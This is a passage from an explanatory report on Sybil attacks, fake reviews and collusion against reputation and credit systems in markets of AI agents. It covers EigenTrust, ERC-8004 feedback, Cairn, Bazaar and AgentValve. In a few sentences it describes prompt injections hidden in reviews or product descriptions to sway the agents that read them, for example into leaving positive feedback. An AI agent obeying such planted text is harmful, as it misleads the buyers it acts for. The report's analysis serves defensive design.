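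Proof of work requires participants to solve a puzzle like Douceur's to register. The electricity this uses costs money, so it acts as a registration fee that nobody receives. A single puzzle at registration makes each name cost something but doesn't limit how many an attacker can collect over time. Making everyone repeatedly solve new puzzles at the same time would limit the number, but honest participants would have to keep paying for electricity too.

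In 2008 Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online persona without having to give a real name. If all the parties take place at the same time, they work as a version of Douceur's simultaneous test, because nobody can attend two at once. An attacker can still pay people to attend and hand over their personas. At $20 each, a thousand personas would cost $20,000. An agent market would also have to allow for people and firms with good reasons to run hundreds of agents. It could link all of an owner's agents to one persona and treat them as a single participant.

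Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to limit each person to one pseudonym per market without revealing to the intermediary that signs it who owns it. The person disguises a pseudonym and sends it to the intermediary, which checks the person's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it. The signature remains valid after the person removes the disguise. The intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym if it appears in the market straight after a request, so people should wait a random time before using theirs. Everyone must also trust the intermediary not to issue extra pseudonyms.

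*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a verified legal entity. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that someone has passed a check without revealing the details. The proof can hide an owner's name from trading partners, but somebody still has to inspect the owner's documents. The market therefore depends on a trusted authority, as one would expect from Douceur's argument, and an attacker can try to deceive that authority with shell companies.

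An attacker who takes over other people's agents avoids these prices, so making new identities more expensive also makes stolen ones more valuable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists such takeovers as another route to a Sybil attack. Moltbook's open database contained the access keys of its 1.5 million agents, so anyone who found it could have posted under any of their names.

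## Reputation scores and collusion against them

Making identities expensive limits how many an attacker can hold, but a buyer still has to decide which ones to trust. A reputation score, computed from reports about a trader's past dealings, is meant to help the buyer decide. KaZaA's ratings and Credence scored files, but an agent that buys a service has no file to look up, so it needs scores for sellers. A seller may use its own Sybil identities to submit some of the reports behind its score.

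### How EigenTrust works

EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from participants with good reputations. This is circular, because those reputations also come from reports, but a computer can calculate the scores by repeating one simple step.

Each participant *i* first counts its own dealings with every partner *j*:

*s*ᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads.

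It then treats negative totals as zero and divides each result by the sum, so that the trust it hands out adds up to 1:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0).

Without this normalisation, a colluder could give its friends arbitrarily high ratings. The drawback is that a known cheat and a stranger both get zero.

In each round, all participants pass their current score on to the partners they trust, in these proportions. If *t*(*k*) is the list of scores after *k* rounds and *C* is the table of all the *c*ᵢⱼ, the next scores are

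*t*(*k*+1) = (1 − *a*)·*C*ᵀ*t*(*k*) + *a*·*p*.

Here *p* divides one unit of trust among a few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's founders, and *a* is the fraction of all trust that returns to them each round. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

In an example network of four agents, A is pre-trusted and trusts only B. B gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to M1, perhaps because M1 once sent it a good file. M1 and M2 collude and trust only each other.

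If *a* = 0, a tenth of the trust that reaches B leaks to M1 each time, and none of it comes back. A and B hold 35% of all trust after 20 rounds and eventually nothing. If *a* = 0.2, the leak continues, but a fifth of all trust returns to A in every round:

| With *a* = 0.2 | A | B | M1 | M2 | Colluders' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 has no accomplice | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | – | 0.03 |
| M1 and M2 collude | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
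| They collude, and *p* is split between A and M1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Adding a hundred more colluders behind M1 would not raise the colluders' total score, *T*, above 0.15. If *t*_B is B's score, then *T* = 0.8(0.1*t*_B + *T*), so *T* = 0.4*t*_B however many colluders there are. They can raise *T* only by earning more trust from B or A.

The first accomplice, M2, does help, though, because M1's own score more than doubles when trust can circulate between the two. Without M2, M1 has nobody to trust, so the algorithm sends its trust back to A. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, that needs only one fake identity.

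EigenTrust therefore stops a group of fake participants from voting itself a high score, as long as the pre-trusted participants are honest. In the last row, *p* includes one colluder, and the colluders hold most of the trust. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's designers, and leave better ways of choosing them to later research. In an open market, nobody has the authority to choose *p* for everyone. Each buyer could choose its own, but a new buyer may not know anyone to include.

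### EigenTrust in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks of about a hundred computers, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of the computers colluded and served only bad files, about 87% of downloads were bad if users picked sources at random, compared with about 10% under EigenTrust. Honest users caused many of the remaining bad downloads, because the simulation had them send a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

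Colluders did the most damage when they served good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They needed fewer good uploads for each bad download when some members served only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners who served only bad ones. With 500 good uploads, a group could cause about 5,000 bad downloads this way, twice as many as when every member mixed good files with bad. The members who serve only good files are hard to catch because they never deliver a bad one.

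Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust works even when 70% of participants are malicious, but this assumes that somebody computes the scores correctly. In the full design, several members of the network compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. They acknowledge that a group making up over 40% of the network could influence the results.

EigenTrust sends 10% of downloads to sources with a score of zero, so that newcomers can build a reputation. A Sybil attacker can fill this pool with new identities, cheat once under each and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues propose to prevent this with a puzzle that people can solve and computers cannot, but in a market of AI agents such a puzzle would also keep out the legitimate traders.

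### Why a neutral score is open to fakes

A reputation function is Sybil-proof if an attacker can't use fake identities to catch up with someone who ranked above it. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as a function that gives everybody the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, so that swapping two participants' names just swaps their scores. Such a function favours nobody in advance, unlike one that starts from a list of trusted participants.

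The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the whole market. Suppose there are 50 traders, and the attacker ranks last. It creates 50 fake identities and has them report exactly the same pattern of trust among themselves as the real traders do. The fake version of the top trader then has the same position in its half of the network as the real one has in the other half. A symmetric function must give the two the same score, so one of the attacker's identities shares first place.

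Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity.

Some asymmetric functions are safer, including one based on maximum flow. It treats each trust relationship as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a seller's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the buyer requesting the score. Any trust that reaches M1's fakes must pass through M1, so none of them can score higher than M1. But an attacker may still overtake others by withdrawing trust that had supported their scores. Loiseau notes that a different function, PathRank, prevents this as well.

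Even so, Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow limits each fake's score but not their total. If a flow of 0.1 reaches M1, each of a hundred fakes behind it can also score 0.1, because the function calculates every score separately. A buyer that spends up to a fixed amount with anyone who scores 0.1 could lose that amount a hundred times, unless a design such as *AgentValve* limits the total.

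Asymmetric functions can also hurt honest traders. If nobody connected to the buyer has dealt with a good seller, that seller gets a score of zero, the same as a newly created fake identity.

### Collusion in Maze

Collusion was also a problem on the file-sharing networks. Maze, a large Chinese network, gave users points for uploading files and deducted points for downloading them. The uploader gained more than the downloader lost, so two accounts could create points by sending each other files. In *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (2007), Lian and colleagues searched the network's complete logs for suspicious patterns and found groups of accounts doing this. The patterns resembled those of spam websites that link to one another to rise in search results.

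The file-sharing network Maze kept central logs of who sent what to whom, but most of the feedback in today's agent registries is not linked to any recorded transaction.

### Four conditions that ERC-8004 scores fail

The ERC-8004 reputation registry can return the average of an agent's feedback. Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that this average must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and found that it meets none.

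Scores can be compared only if they measure the same thing on the same scale, but reviewers can enter almost any number under any tag. On Base, 764 entries were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. On Ethereum, entries tagged "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, so a 4 could be nearly the best score or nearly the worst.

A few hostile reports must not be able to move the score far. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

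(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. The contract accepts values far larger than that. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick but not the problem, since the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

A reputation score is reliable only if each report comes from a real transaction. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback on the three blockchains they studied had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. They also checked whether reviewers on Base had paid but left out the proof. Only 6.2% had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that the x402 payment protocol uses.

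Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn. In practice, it costs about as much as posting one review, which is a fraction of a cent on BSC and Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of the attack. That ratio somewhat overstates the potential gain, because an attacker wouldn't capture everything the agent earns. But agents have earned little so far, so the manipulation measured to date may be mild compared with what a richer market would attract.

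| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of moving a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ERC-8004 standard warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and the contract's averaging function requires the caller to name the reviewers to include. This list plays the same role as EigenTrust's *p*, and the buyer has to supply it. The standard anticipates services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these didn't yet exist.

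### Shared funders

The percentages of flagged reviewers depend on a test of who funded their wallets. A new wallet needs a small amount of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent each reviewer that currency, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They treated reviewers with the same original funder as one suspected group.

Honest reviewers can share a funder. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from a few wallets, so two strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange may look linked. A company that sets up wallets for its customers' agents would create the same pattern. The test ignores funders that are smart contracts, but an exchange's withdrawal wallet is usually an ordinary account. Unless somebody removes such wallets first, the test will probably flag many unrelated people, so the 90.6% for Base is best read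 as the share of reviewers with a common funder.

The test can also miss real groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The test excludes contract funders, so it missed this group, which the researchers found through a separate analysis of behaviour.

Other behaviour supports many of the flags. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Twenty independent customers would be very unlikely to do this, but 70 is also an odd score for someone trying to promote an agent. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback lowered the median agent's score by 9 points on BSC and raised it by 11 on Ethereum. Some flagged groups may therefore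 be automated rating services that run many wallets, rather than sellers praising themselves. In either case, a buyer should not count their reviews as independent opinions.

### Feedback tied to payment

Among other fixes, Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring every review to refer to a payment or a verified task. This would exclude reviewers who have never bought anything, and those reviewers wrote most of the feedback on Base.

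A seller can buy from itself. It sends $10 to a fake customer, which uses the money to buy from the seller and leaves a glowing review. The seller then sends the same $10 to the next fake customer. A thousand purchases create $10,000 of recorded sales. On Base, the thousand reviews would cost about $2.70 in total at the median fee. The purchases would cost almost nothing, as with the circular x402 payments that Ling and colleagues found.

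Fees that the seller can't recover make fake purchases more expensive. If an escrow service keeps 5% of each payment, the thousand purchases cost the seller $500. A buyer could therefore weight each review by the unrecoverable fee the reviewer paid. But honest customers would also pay the 5%, and an attacker could set up its own escrow service and collect the fees itself, so the buyer would need a list of trusted escrow services.

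Few reviews include proof of payment, and that proof usually doesn't show that the money was for the agent under review. On Base, 668 of the 669 reviews with an x402 payment reference refer to payments into a single contract, the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow contract. The contract later pays sellers at addresses that don't match the wallets in their ERC-8004 entries, so the reference shows only that somebody paid into the contract.

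A review backed by a payment can still be dishonest. A rival can buy one item for less than a cent and attach the genuine proof of payment to a false complaint.

### Weighting the reviewers

Xiong and colleagues also recommend replacing the average with a median and limiting each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median can withstand dishonest ratings as long as they are fewer than half of the total. But rated agents have only two to seven ratings on average, depending on the blockchain, so a handful of fake ratings can often form a majority.

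A market could instead limit the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder. An attacker would then need separate sources of money for its reviewers. But this approach would have the same errors as the shared-funder test, and thousands of customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote.

Reviewers could also put down a stake, but an attacker can try to capture the jury that decides which reviews are false.

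Another idea is to pay reviewers for honesty. In the peer-prediction method that Loiseau describes, a reviewer's reward depends on how well their report predicts another reviewer's. Suppose half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. A reviewer who has had a bad experience should then expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer reports a good one, compared with 71% for a reviewer who has had a good experience. The method calculates this prediction from the reviewer's report, then scores the reviewer by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other reviewer actually reported. If everyone else is honest, a reviewer maximizes their expected reward by reporting honestly.

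But the method fails against collusion. Honest reviewers lose 0.63 points on average, while a group that always reports a good experience loses only 0.34, because its members predict each other perfectly well. Loiseau notes that this equilibrium exists but considers it less likely. That may be true of people who don't know each other, but an operator that controls both reviewers can choose the more profitable answer.

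### Written records read by language models

A buyer can't learn from a number alone why somebody liked a seller. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and write a review afterwards. Each review has a score between 0 and 1 and can include the task, the reasons for the score and what went wrong. An agent can search these texts for experiences with tasks similar to its own. To keep the overhead of reviewing low, a small language model can read an excerpt of each result and write the review automatically.

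Cairn also computes an overall score that allows for how much evidence there is. It starts with *α* = *β* = 1. A review with score *s* and weight *w* adds *ws* to *α* and *w*(1 − *s*) to *β*. The overall score is

*c*·*α*/(*α* + *β*) + (1 − *c*)/2, with *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3),

where *n* is the total weight of the reviews. Older reviews lose half their weight every three days. A seller without reviews scores 0.5, and one terrible review lowers this only to 0.46, so a single liar has little influence.

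In simulations, reviewers who gave every honest agent a score of zero did almost no harm until they approached half of the network, at which point nearly all honest agents came to look bad. If the shared-funder test is even roughly right, the share of dishonest reviewers on Base passed that point long ago.

The simulations also showed that buyers can be too careful. Cairn identified almost all the liars when agents chose partners at random, but hardly any when agents dealt only with partners that had good scores and enough reviews, because nobody gathered evidence about the rest. Some buyers therefore have to keep trying doubtful sellers and bear the losses.

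Written reviews have a similar gap, because a search for a suitable seller may leave out complaints. Chard and colleagues ran 894 searches on Cairn's real reviews. Each search used a description of a task an agent had done, and they checked whether the tool the agent had used appeared in the first five results. For most tools, it did in 72% of cases, but for tools with mostly bad reviews, it did in only 34%, because complaints tend to read less like task descriptions than success stories do.

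Chard and colleagues also had a language model judge 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook. The model's scores were unrelated to the agents' upvotes but largely matched those of a second model. The researchers conclude that the method separates trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones. The evidence for this is thin, because the low-scoring comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting, and agreement between two models on a comment's quality doesn't show whether its author would cheat a customer.

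Text also gives attackers more options. A language model can vary the wording of fake reviews as easily as that of forum posts, and a review can contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it. Cairn gives the lowest score to any result that tries to instruct its judge, but only if the judge notices the attempt. Like the other repairs, written records help most when the buyer already has some reason to believe their authors.

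### Honest on small jobs, dishonest on a large one

All these systems protect poorly against a seller who earns a good record honestly and then cheats. Suppose a seller of photographs fills 50 ten-cent orders from real customers, all as described. The engineering firm's agent sees the record and places a $500 order, and the seller sends worthless pictures.

The seller's share of good reviews falls from 100% to 98%. If all the sales happened on one day, its score in Cairn falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Its score in EigenTrust doesn't fall at all. The firm had not dealt with the seller before the fraud, so it already gave the seller zero trust, the lowest value possible. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't address a similar case, in which a source sends one virus for every 99 good files.

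Weighting reviews by order value would help the next buyer, since only 1% of the seller's sales by value were honest. But it would also give sellers a reason to fake large sales to themselves. Chard and colleagues found that Cairn detected 95% of agents that started out honest and later turned bad, but it relied on reviews by agents they had already let down.

A buyer can protect itself better by comparing the size of its order with the largest order the seller has completed for customers the buyer has reason to believe. Fifty honest ten-cent sales are good evidence about the next ten-cent sale but very little evidence about a $500 one. The median regular seller on Base takes in $2.50 a month, so a single $500 fraud would bring in as much as nearly 17 years of honest trading, and the loss of a good reputation is unlikely to deter it.

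## Limiting losses with trust paths and credit limits

The photograph seller could steal $500 after only $5 of honest sales because a reputation score doesn't limit what a buyer may spend. A different kind of system limits how much all fake identities together can steal, without trying to tell honest traders from dishonest ones. Under such a limit, $5 of honest sales would let the seller steal about $5.

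### Why more identities don't raise the limit

These systems use a trust network, a graph in which each point is a trader. Each link has a capacity, which is the most money that one trader will risk on another. Two strangers can trade through a chain of links. If the engineering firm trusts the GPU seller with up to $12, and the GPU seller trusts the photograph seller with up to $8, the firm can spend up to $8 with the photograph seller. A buyer can also split a payment across several chains.

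Now imagine a line around all the dishonest identities. Every chain from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller has to cross that line somewhere, so the money at risk at any moment can't exceed the total capacity of the links that cross it:

money at risk ≤ Σ *c*ᵢⱼ, summed over every honest *i* and dishonest *j*,

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the capacity of the link from *i* to *j*. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two links of 10 each lead from honest traders to an attacker's identities, so the honest traders can lose at most 20. The attacker can add thousands of identities and raise the links among them to 1,000 each, but this doesn't change the two links that matter.

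The inequality holds for every way of dividing the traders into two groups, including the true division between honest and fake traders, so nobody has to know which traders are fake. But each payment has to use up capacity. Otherwise, every fake behind a link could receive the full amount the link allows, as with scores based on maximum flow.

### Ostra, SumUp and Bazaar

In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (2012), Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this approach Sybil tolerance, in contrast to Sybil detection, which tries to identify the fake identities. One of their examples is Ostra, a 2008 system that limits spam. A message gets through only if a chain of acquaintances with enough credit connects the sender to the recipient, and each message uses up some of that credit. SumUp, from 2009, applies the same method to votes on online content. If a thousand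 fake voters are connected to everyone else by only three links with one credit each, they can cast only three votes.

Post, Shah and Mislove applied the idea to online shopping in *Bazaar* (2011). They mention an eBay user who created 260 accounts, made up positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people. Bazaar links two users when they complete a sale, and the link's capacity is the total value of their successful deals. Before each purchase, the marketplace checks whether the paths linking the buyer to the seller have enough combined capacity to cover the price, and flags the purchase if they don't. Fake feedback among the 260 accounts would not have added any capacity between them and their victims.

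A newcomer has no links and so can't trade. Friends can vouch for the newcomer, which puts their own links at risk, or the newcomer can leave a deposit with the marketplace. The marketplace then creates links of the same value and keeps the deposit if the newcomer cheats.

The researchers tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's UK site, covering 8.9 million purchases in five categories. They built the network from a random 80% of the data and replayed the rest. Bazaar wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of the purchases that ended in positive feedback, depending on the category. In a separate calculation, the researchers estimated that it would have flagged £164,791 worth of purchases that ended in negative feedback, 36% of the total.

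These results are encouraging but probably too favourable. The error rate covers only users with at least five transactions, because many of the others had made just one and had no links to anyone else. But the fraud estimate appears to cover all sellers, and it counts any negative feedback that exceeds a seller's positive feedback by value. Blocking a dishonest newcomer therefore counts as a success for Bazaar, while blocking an honest one doesn't count as an error. Some of the negative feedback may also have come from buyers who simply regretted a purchase.

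### How AgentValve works

Bazaar needs an operator who sees every sale and can block it. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, gives this job to a smart contract. Anyone can search for a chain of links between buyer and seller, since the state of the network is public. The contract then checks the chain, sends the money to the seller and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link, so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback, much as in Bazaar. If the engineering firm pays the photograph seller $5 through the GPU seller, the available capacities change as follows:

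| | Firm to GPU seller | GPU seller to photograph seller | Firm to photograph seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $12 | $8 | none |
| Before feedback | $7 | $3 | none |
| After positive feedback | $12 | $8 | $5 |
| After neutral feedback or none by the deadline | $12 | $8 | none |
| After negative feedback | $7 | $3 | none |

Positive feedback creates a direct link, so the firm's next small order needs no intermediary. Negative feedback permanently destroys the reserved capacity. The seller keeps the money either way, so a cheated buyer can lose a whole payment, and the limit protects honest traders only as a group.

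AgentValve's links run only from buyer to seller, while Bazaar's run both ways. On Bazaar, a fraudster could buy $500 of goods, resell them and then use the $500 of trust from those purchases to cheat as a seller. On AgentValve, a purchase doesn't make the seller trust the buyer.

### Buyers who attack the network

Because complaints destroy capacity, a malicious buyer can use them to damage the network. Suppose the contract allows chains of up to six links. An attacker buys $10 of photographs from an honest seller and leaves positive feedback, which gives it a $10 link to the honest part of the network. It then pays $10 to a second identity it controls through a chain of five honest traders, the last of whom trusts that identity. When the attacker complains about this second payment, the contract destroys $10 of capacity on all six links, four of which connect honest traders to each other.

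The attacker has destroyed $40 of trust between honest traders, and it still has the photographs and the $10 it paid itself. The complaint also destroyed the attacker's link into the network, so it needs to buy from an honest seller again before it can repeat the attack.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains can have up to *H* links, an attacker can destroy at most *H* − 1 times what it has paid to honest traders. They also show that a more exact limit is *H* − 2 times for chains of three or more links, which matches the $40 in the example. However, the proof doesn't subtract refunds from these payments. An attacker who gets its $10 back keeps the link, so the attack could cost much less than the formula suggests.

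### Tests and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from about six months of Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents. They treated parts of this network as hostile and attached up to 10,000 fake identities to them. Adding fakes didn't change the amount at risk with the prototype, but the amount grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simple rules that set spending limits by the number or value of good reviews. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. The test doesn't show how much trust real attackers could earn.

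A payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. Most payments should need only one link, since 87% of the payments in the data went to someone the payer had paid before. Payments over more links cost more, and feedback adds $0.01 to $0.07. The payment fee alone would be about 7 to 35 times the median x402 payment on Base. A cheaper blockchain would help, but at these prices AgentValve makes more sense for a $50 dataset than for data bought by the call.

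### Honest founders, paying newcomers and prompt feedback

AgentValve creates its first links through a few participants called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest, much as EigenTrust relies on its pre-trusted participants. New buyers make their first purchases through a TrustRoot, so a dishonest TrustRoot could lead them to its own fake sellers.

A new seller pays a fee that it can't get back and receives an equal amount of trust. If it pays $10 and immediately cheats buyers out of $10, it gains nothing. But the fee also keeps out honest sellers who earn little. *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (2026) describes an alternative for loans, in which a sponsor passes part of its own credit limit to a newcomer. A sponsor with a limit of $100 who passes on $20 has $80 left, so sponsoring a thousand fake newcomers creates no extra credit. However, an honest newcomer has to find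 a sponsor.

The assumption about feedback is harder to meet. AgentValve relies on honest buyers to report fraud before a deadline, but a backdoor in the bridge photographs might not show until long after. If the firm gives no feedback in time, the seller regains its capacity and can cheat the next customer. With a limit of $20 and a weekly deadline, it could take more than $1,000 in a year. If its customers are satisfied at first and leave positive feedback, each $20 of bad photographs also raises the limit by $20. A prompt injection in the photographs' descriptions might get the buyer's agent to leave that feedback.

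Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to a single moment, not to total losses over time. They suggest different deadlines for different services. Longer deadlines give buyers more time to notice a fault but tie up capacity for longer. A malicious buyer can block other people's purchases by repeatedly reserving capacity and letting the deadline pass.

Buyers also have a reason not to complain. Post and colleagues argue that false complaints are unattractive because they use up the complainer's own links, but honest complaints use them up too. In the table above, a complaint reduces the firm's capacity to trade through the GPU seller by $5, even though that seller did nothing wrong.

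*Anduin* (2026) avoids the problem by using payments alone. It rates a new seller by how much payment flow reaches it from sellers the buyer already pays. Its data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers between March and August 2026. Since it needs neither reviews nor changes to the payment system, it suits tiny purchases better than AgentValve does. But a payment doesn't show whether the goods were satisfactory.

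### Credit between pairs of traders

Traders can also limit their losses without a shared record of the whole network. With bilateral credit, each pair keeps its own balance and agrees how far either side may go into debt. Offset's *Mutual Credit Protocol* notes that two people could do this with pen and paper. Bilateral credit is more complicated when strangers trade through a common partner. Suppose B wants to buy something from D for $10, and both have an account with C. B can owe C $10 while C owes D $10. C's net balance doesn't change, and B and D don't have to trust each other.

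Grothoff's *An Excess-Based Economic Model for Resource Allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes an earlier use of this idea in GNUnet, an anonymous file-sharing network that allocated resources according to trust between its members, without payments or a central authority.

If a trader never pays its debts, each partner loses at most the credit it gave that trader. The weak point is the initial credit given to newcomers. If a hundred traders each allow every newcomer ten cents, an attacker can take $10 with one identity and $10,000 with a thousand. Giving newcomers no credit prevents this but leaves them unable to buy anything on credit.

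A market could require newcomers to leave a deposit as large as their credit limit, but this would tie up more money as trade grows. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (Chen and Golab, 2026) examines when a payment system can offer more credit than the deposit covers. A trader with a $10 deposit and a $15 limit gains $5 by not paying, so it has a reason to pay only if staying in the market is worth more than $5 to it.

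AI agents have used bilateral credit in at least one small experiment. Viggo ran 134 agents on knarr, a peer-to-peer protocol, where they exchanged poems, negotiated trades and played casino games. They produced 2,573 credit positions between pairs and 10,583 signed receipts. Of the agents that gambled, 97% took without giving in return, but they could keep taking only until their credit ran out.

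The credit limits worked as intended, but this is weak evidence that they would work in a real market. All the agents ran on two consumer graphics cards, so one person probably controlled them all and outsiders had little reason to attack. Viggo proposes that credit limits that adapt to behaviour could also resist Sybil attacks, but the experiment couldn't test this because nobody stood to gain from creating fake identities.

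### Unclear boundaries and blocked trade

A common criticism of defences based on trust networks is that honest and dishonest participants may not form two clearly separate groups. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) studied four such defences, including SumUp, and found that all four in effect look for a close-knit community around a trusted member and rank everyone else lower. This works if all honest members belong to one community, but real networks often contain several communities with few links between them.

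The researchers attached fake identities to eight real networks, including groups of Facebook users and scientists who had written papers together. The more divided a network was, the worse the defences did, with a correlation of −0.81. In the most divided networks, the defences were little better than chance at ranking honest members above fakes. In a network of graduate students on Facebook, attackers who placed their links close to the trusted member got their fakes ranked above honest students.

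This is a serious problem for systems that try to detect fakes, but less so for those that limit losses, because a limit on flow holds wherever the boundary lies. Viswanath and colleagues wrote in a 2012 paper that much of the earlier analysis, including their own, had generalised too much from a few systems. Divisions between honest groups still matter for systems that limit losses, because trade between two groups with few links can use up the capacity of those links and block further purchases. Attackers with identities in both groups could also use it up deliberately.

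A limit on flow also does not stop dishonest sellers from gaining many links, because they can earn links through ordinary sales. On AgentValve, a seller who sells $30 of good data in a year can then steal about $30, roughly doubling its income for the year.

These limits hurt honest strangers most. In the Ethereum network that Zhang and colleagues used, only 1.8% of possible buyer-seller pairs were connected by any chain of links. Among connected pairs, 44% of sampled payments exceeded what the network could carry, though each was worth at most about $12. Only about 1% of all possible pairs could therefore have made such a payment. The network was also fragile, since removing the 50 most central of its 1,628 links disconnected half of the connected pairs.

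Zhang and colleagues expect these problems to ease as the market grows. In their simulated network of 8,192 traders with six outgoing links each, nearly every payment went through when it could use at least two chains of up to eight links. But the simulation may overstate the success rate if real traders form separate groups, as people do in many social networks.

Post and colleagues suggest that a market could require escrow or insurance for purchases that exceed the limit, instead of blocking them. The engineering firm could then buy from a seller that nobody it knows has used, but it would have to pay for the extra protection.

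## Payment, delivery and free-riding

After agreeing on a price, a buyer and a seller still have to decide who goes first. Whoever does can be cheated, because the seller could keep the engineering firm's money and send nothing, or the firm could keep the photographs and not pay. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because at some point one side will have everything it wants before the other does, and it can then stop replying. To guarantee a fair swap, two strangers therefore need a third party or a way to make payment and delivery happen together.

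### Free-riding on Gnutella and BitTorrent

The file-sharing networks had no payments, so their version of this problem was free-riding, where people took files and shared none. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled a day of messages on that network and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharers returned nearly half of all responses. They warned that the network might collapse, and *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that performance was getting worse. But *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* argues from mathematical models that such networks can work well with many free-riders. That is plausible for songs, because an upload uses only some of the sharer's bandwidth and a few generous users can serve everyone. It is less plausible for GPU time, because when a buyer uses an hour without paying, the seller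 can't sell that hour to anyone else.

BitTorrent tried to make people contribute through a rule known as tit-for-tat:

1. Each downloader's program connects to dozens of others in the swarm but uploads to only a few at a time, typically four or five.
2. Every ten seconds, it checks who has been sending it data fastest and gives most of its upload slots to them.
3. Every 30 seconds, it gives one slot to a random member, whatever that member has sent. This lets newcomers get their first pieces and helps the program find better partners.
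4. A program that has the whole file needs nothing more from the others. If its user leaves it running, it becomes a seeder and uploads for free.

Free riders can exploit the free uploads in the last two steps. In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues built BitThief, a program that never uploads real data. It still downloaded whole files, and reached high speeds even in swarms without seeders. One random slot provides little data, but a program that contacts very many members can collect many slots.

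Another program, BitTyrant, uploaded data, but only as much as it had to. Ordinary programs split their upload speed evenly among their chosen partners, so those with fast connections often uploaded more than was needed to keep receiving data. BitTyrant estimated the least that would keep each partner sending, and used the spare capacity to attract more partners. On live swarms, it improved performance by a median of 70% for a user with a 1-megabit connection. But if everyone used such a program, average performance could fall.

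### Paying in small pieces

Cheating on BitTorrent did limited damage because each trade was small. Someone who sent a few hundred kilobytes and got nothing back could switch to another partner. Splitting a payment into small parts limits losses in the same way. If a firm buys $10 worth of photographs in 100 equal batches and pays for each batch just before it arrives, it loses only ten cents if the seller stops delivering.

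Transaction fees limit how small the batches can be. If the total price is *P*, each payment costs *c* in fees and there are *n* batches, the money at risk plus the fees comes to

*P*/*n* + *cn*,

which is smallest when *n* = √(*P*/*c*). You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, put the fee for an ordinary x402 payment on Base at about $0.0007. For $10 of photographs, the best number of batches is then about 120, with about eight cents at risk and another eight cents in fees.

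Not everything that agents buy can be split like this:

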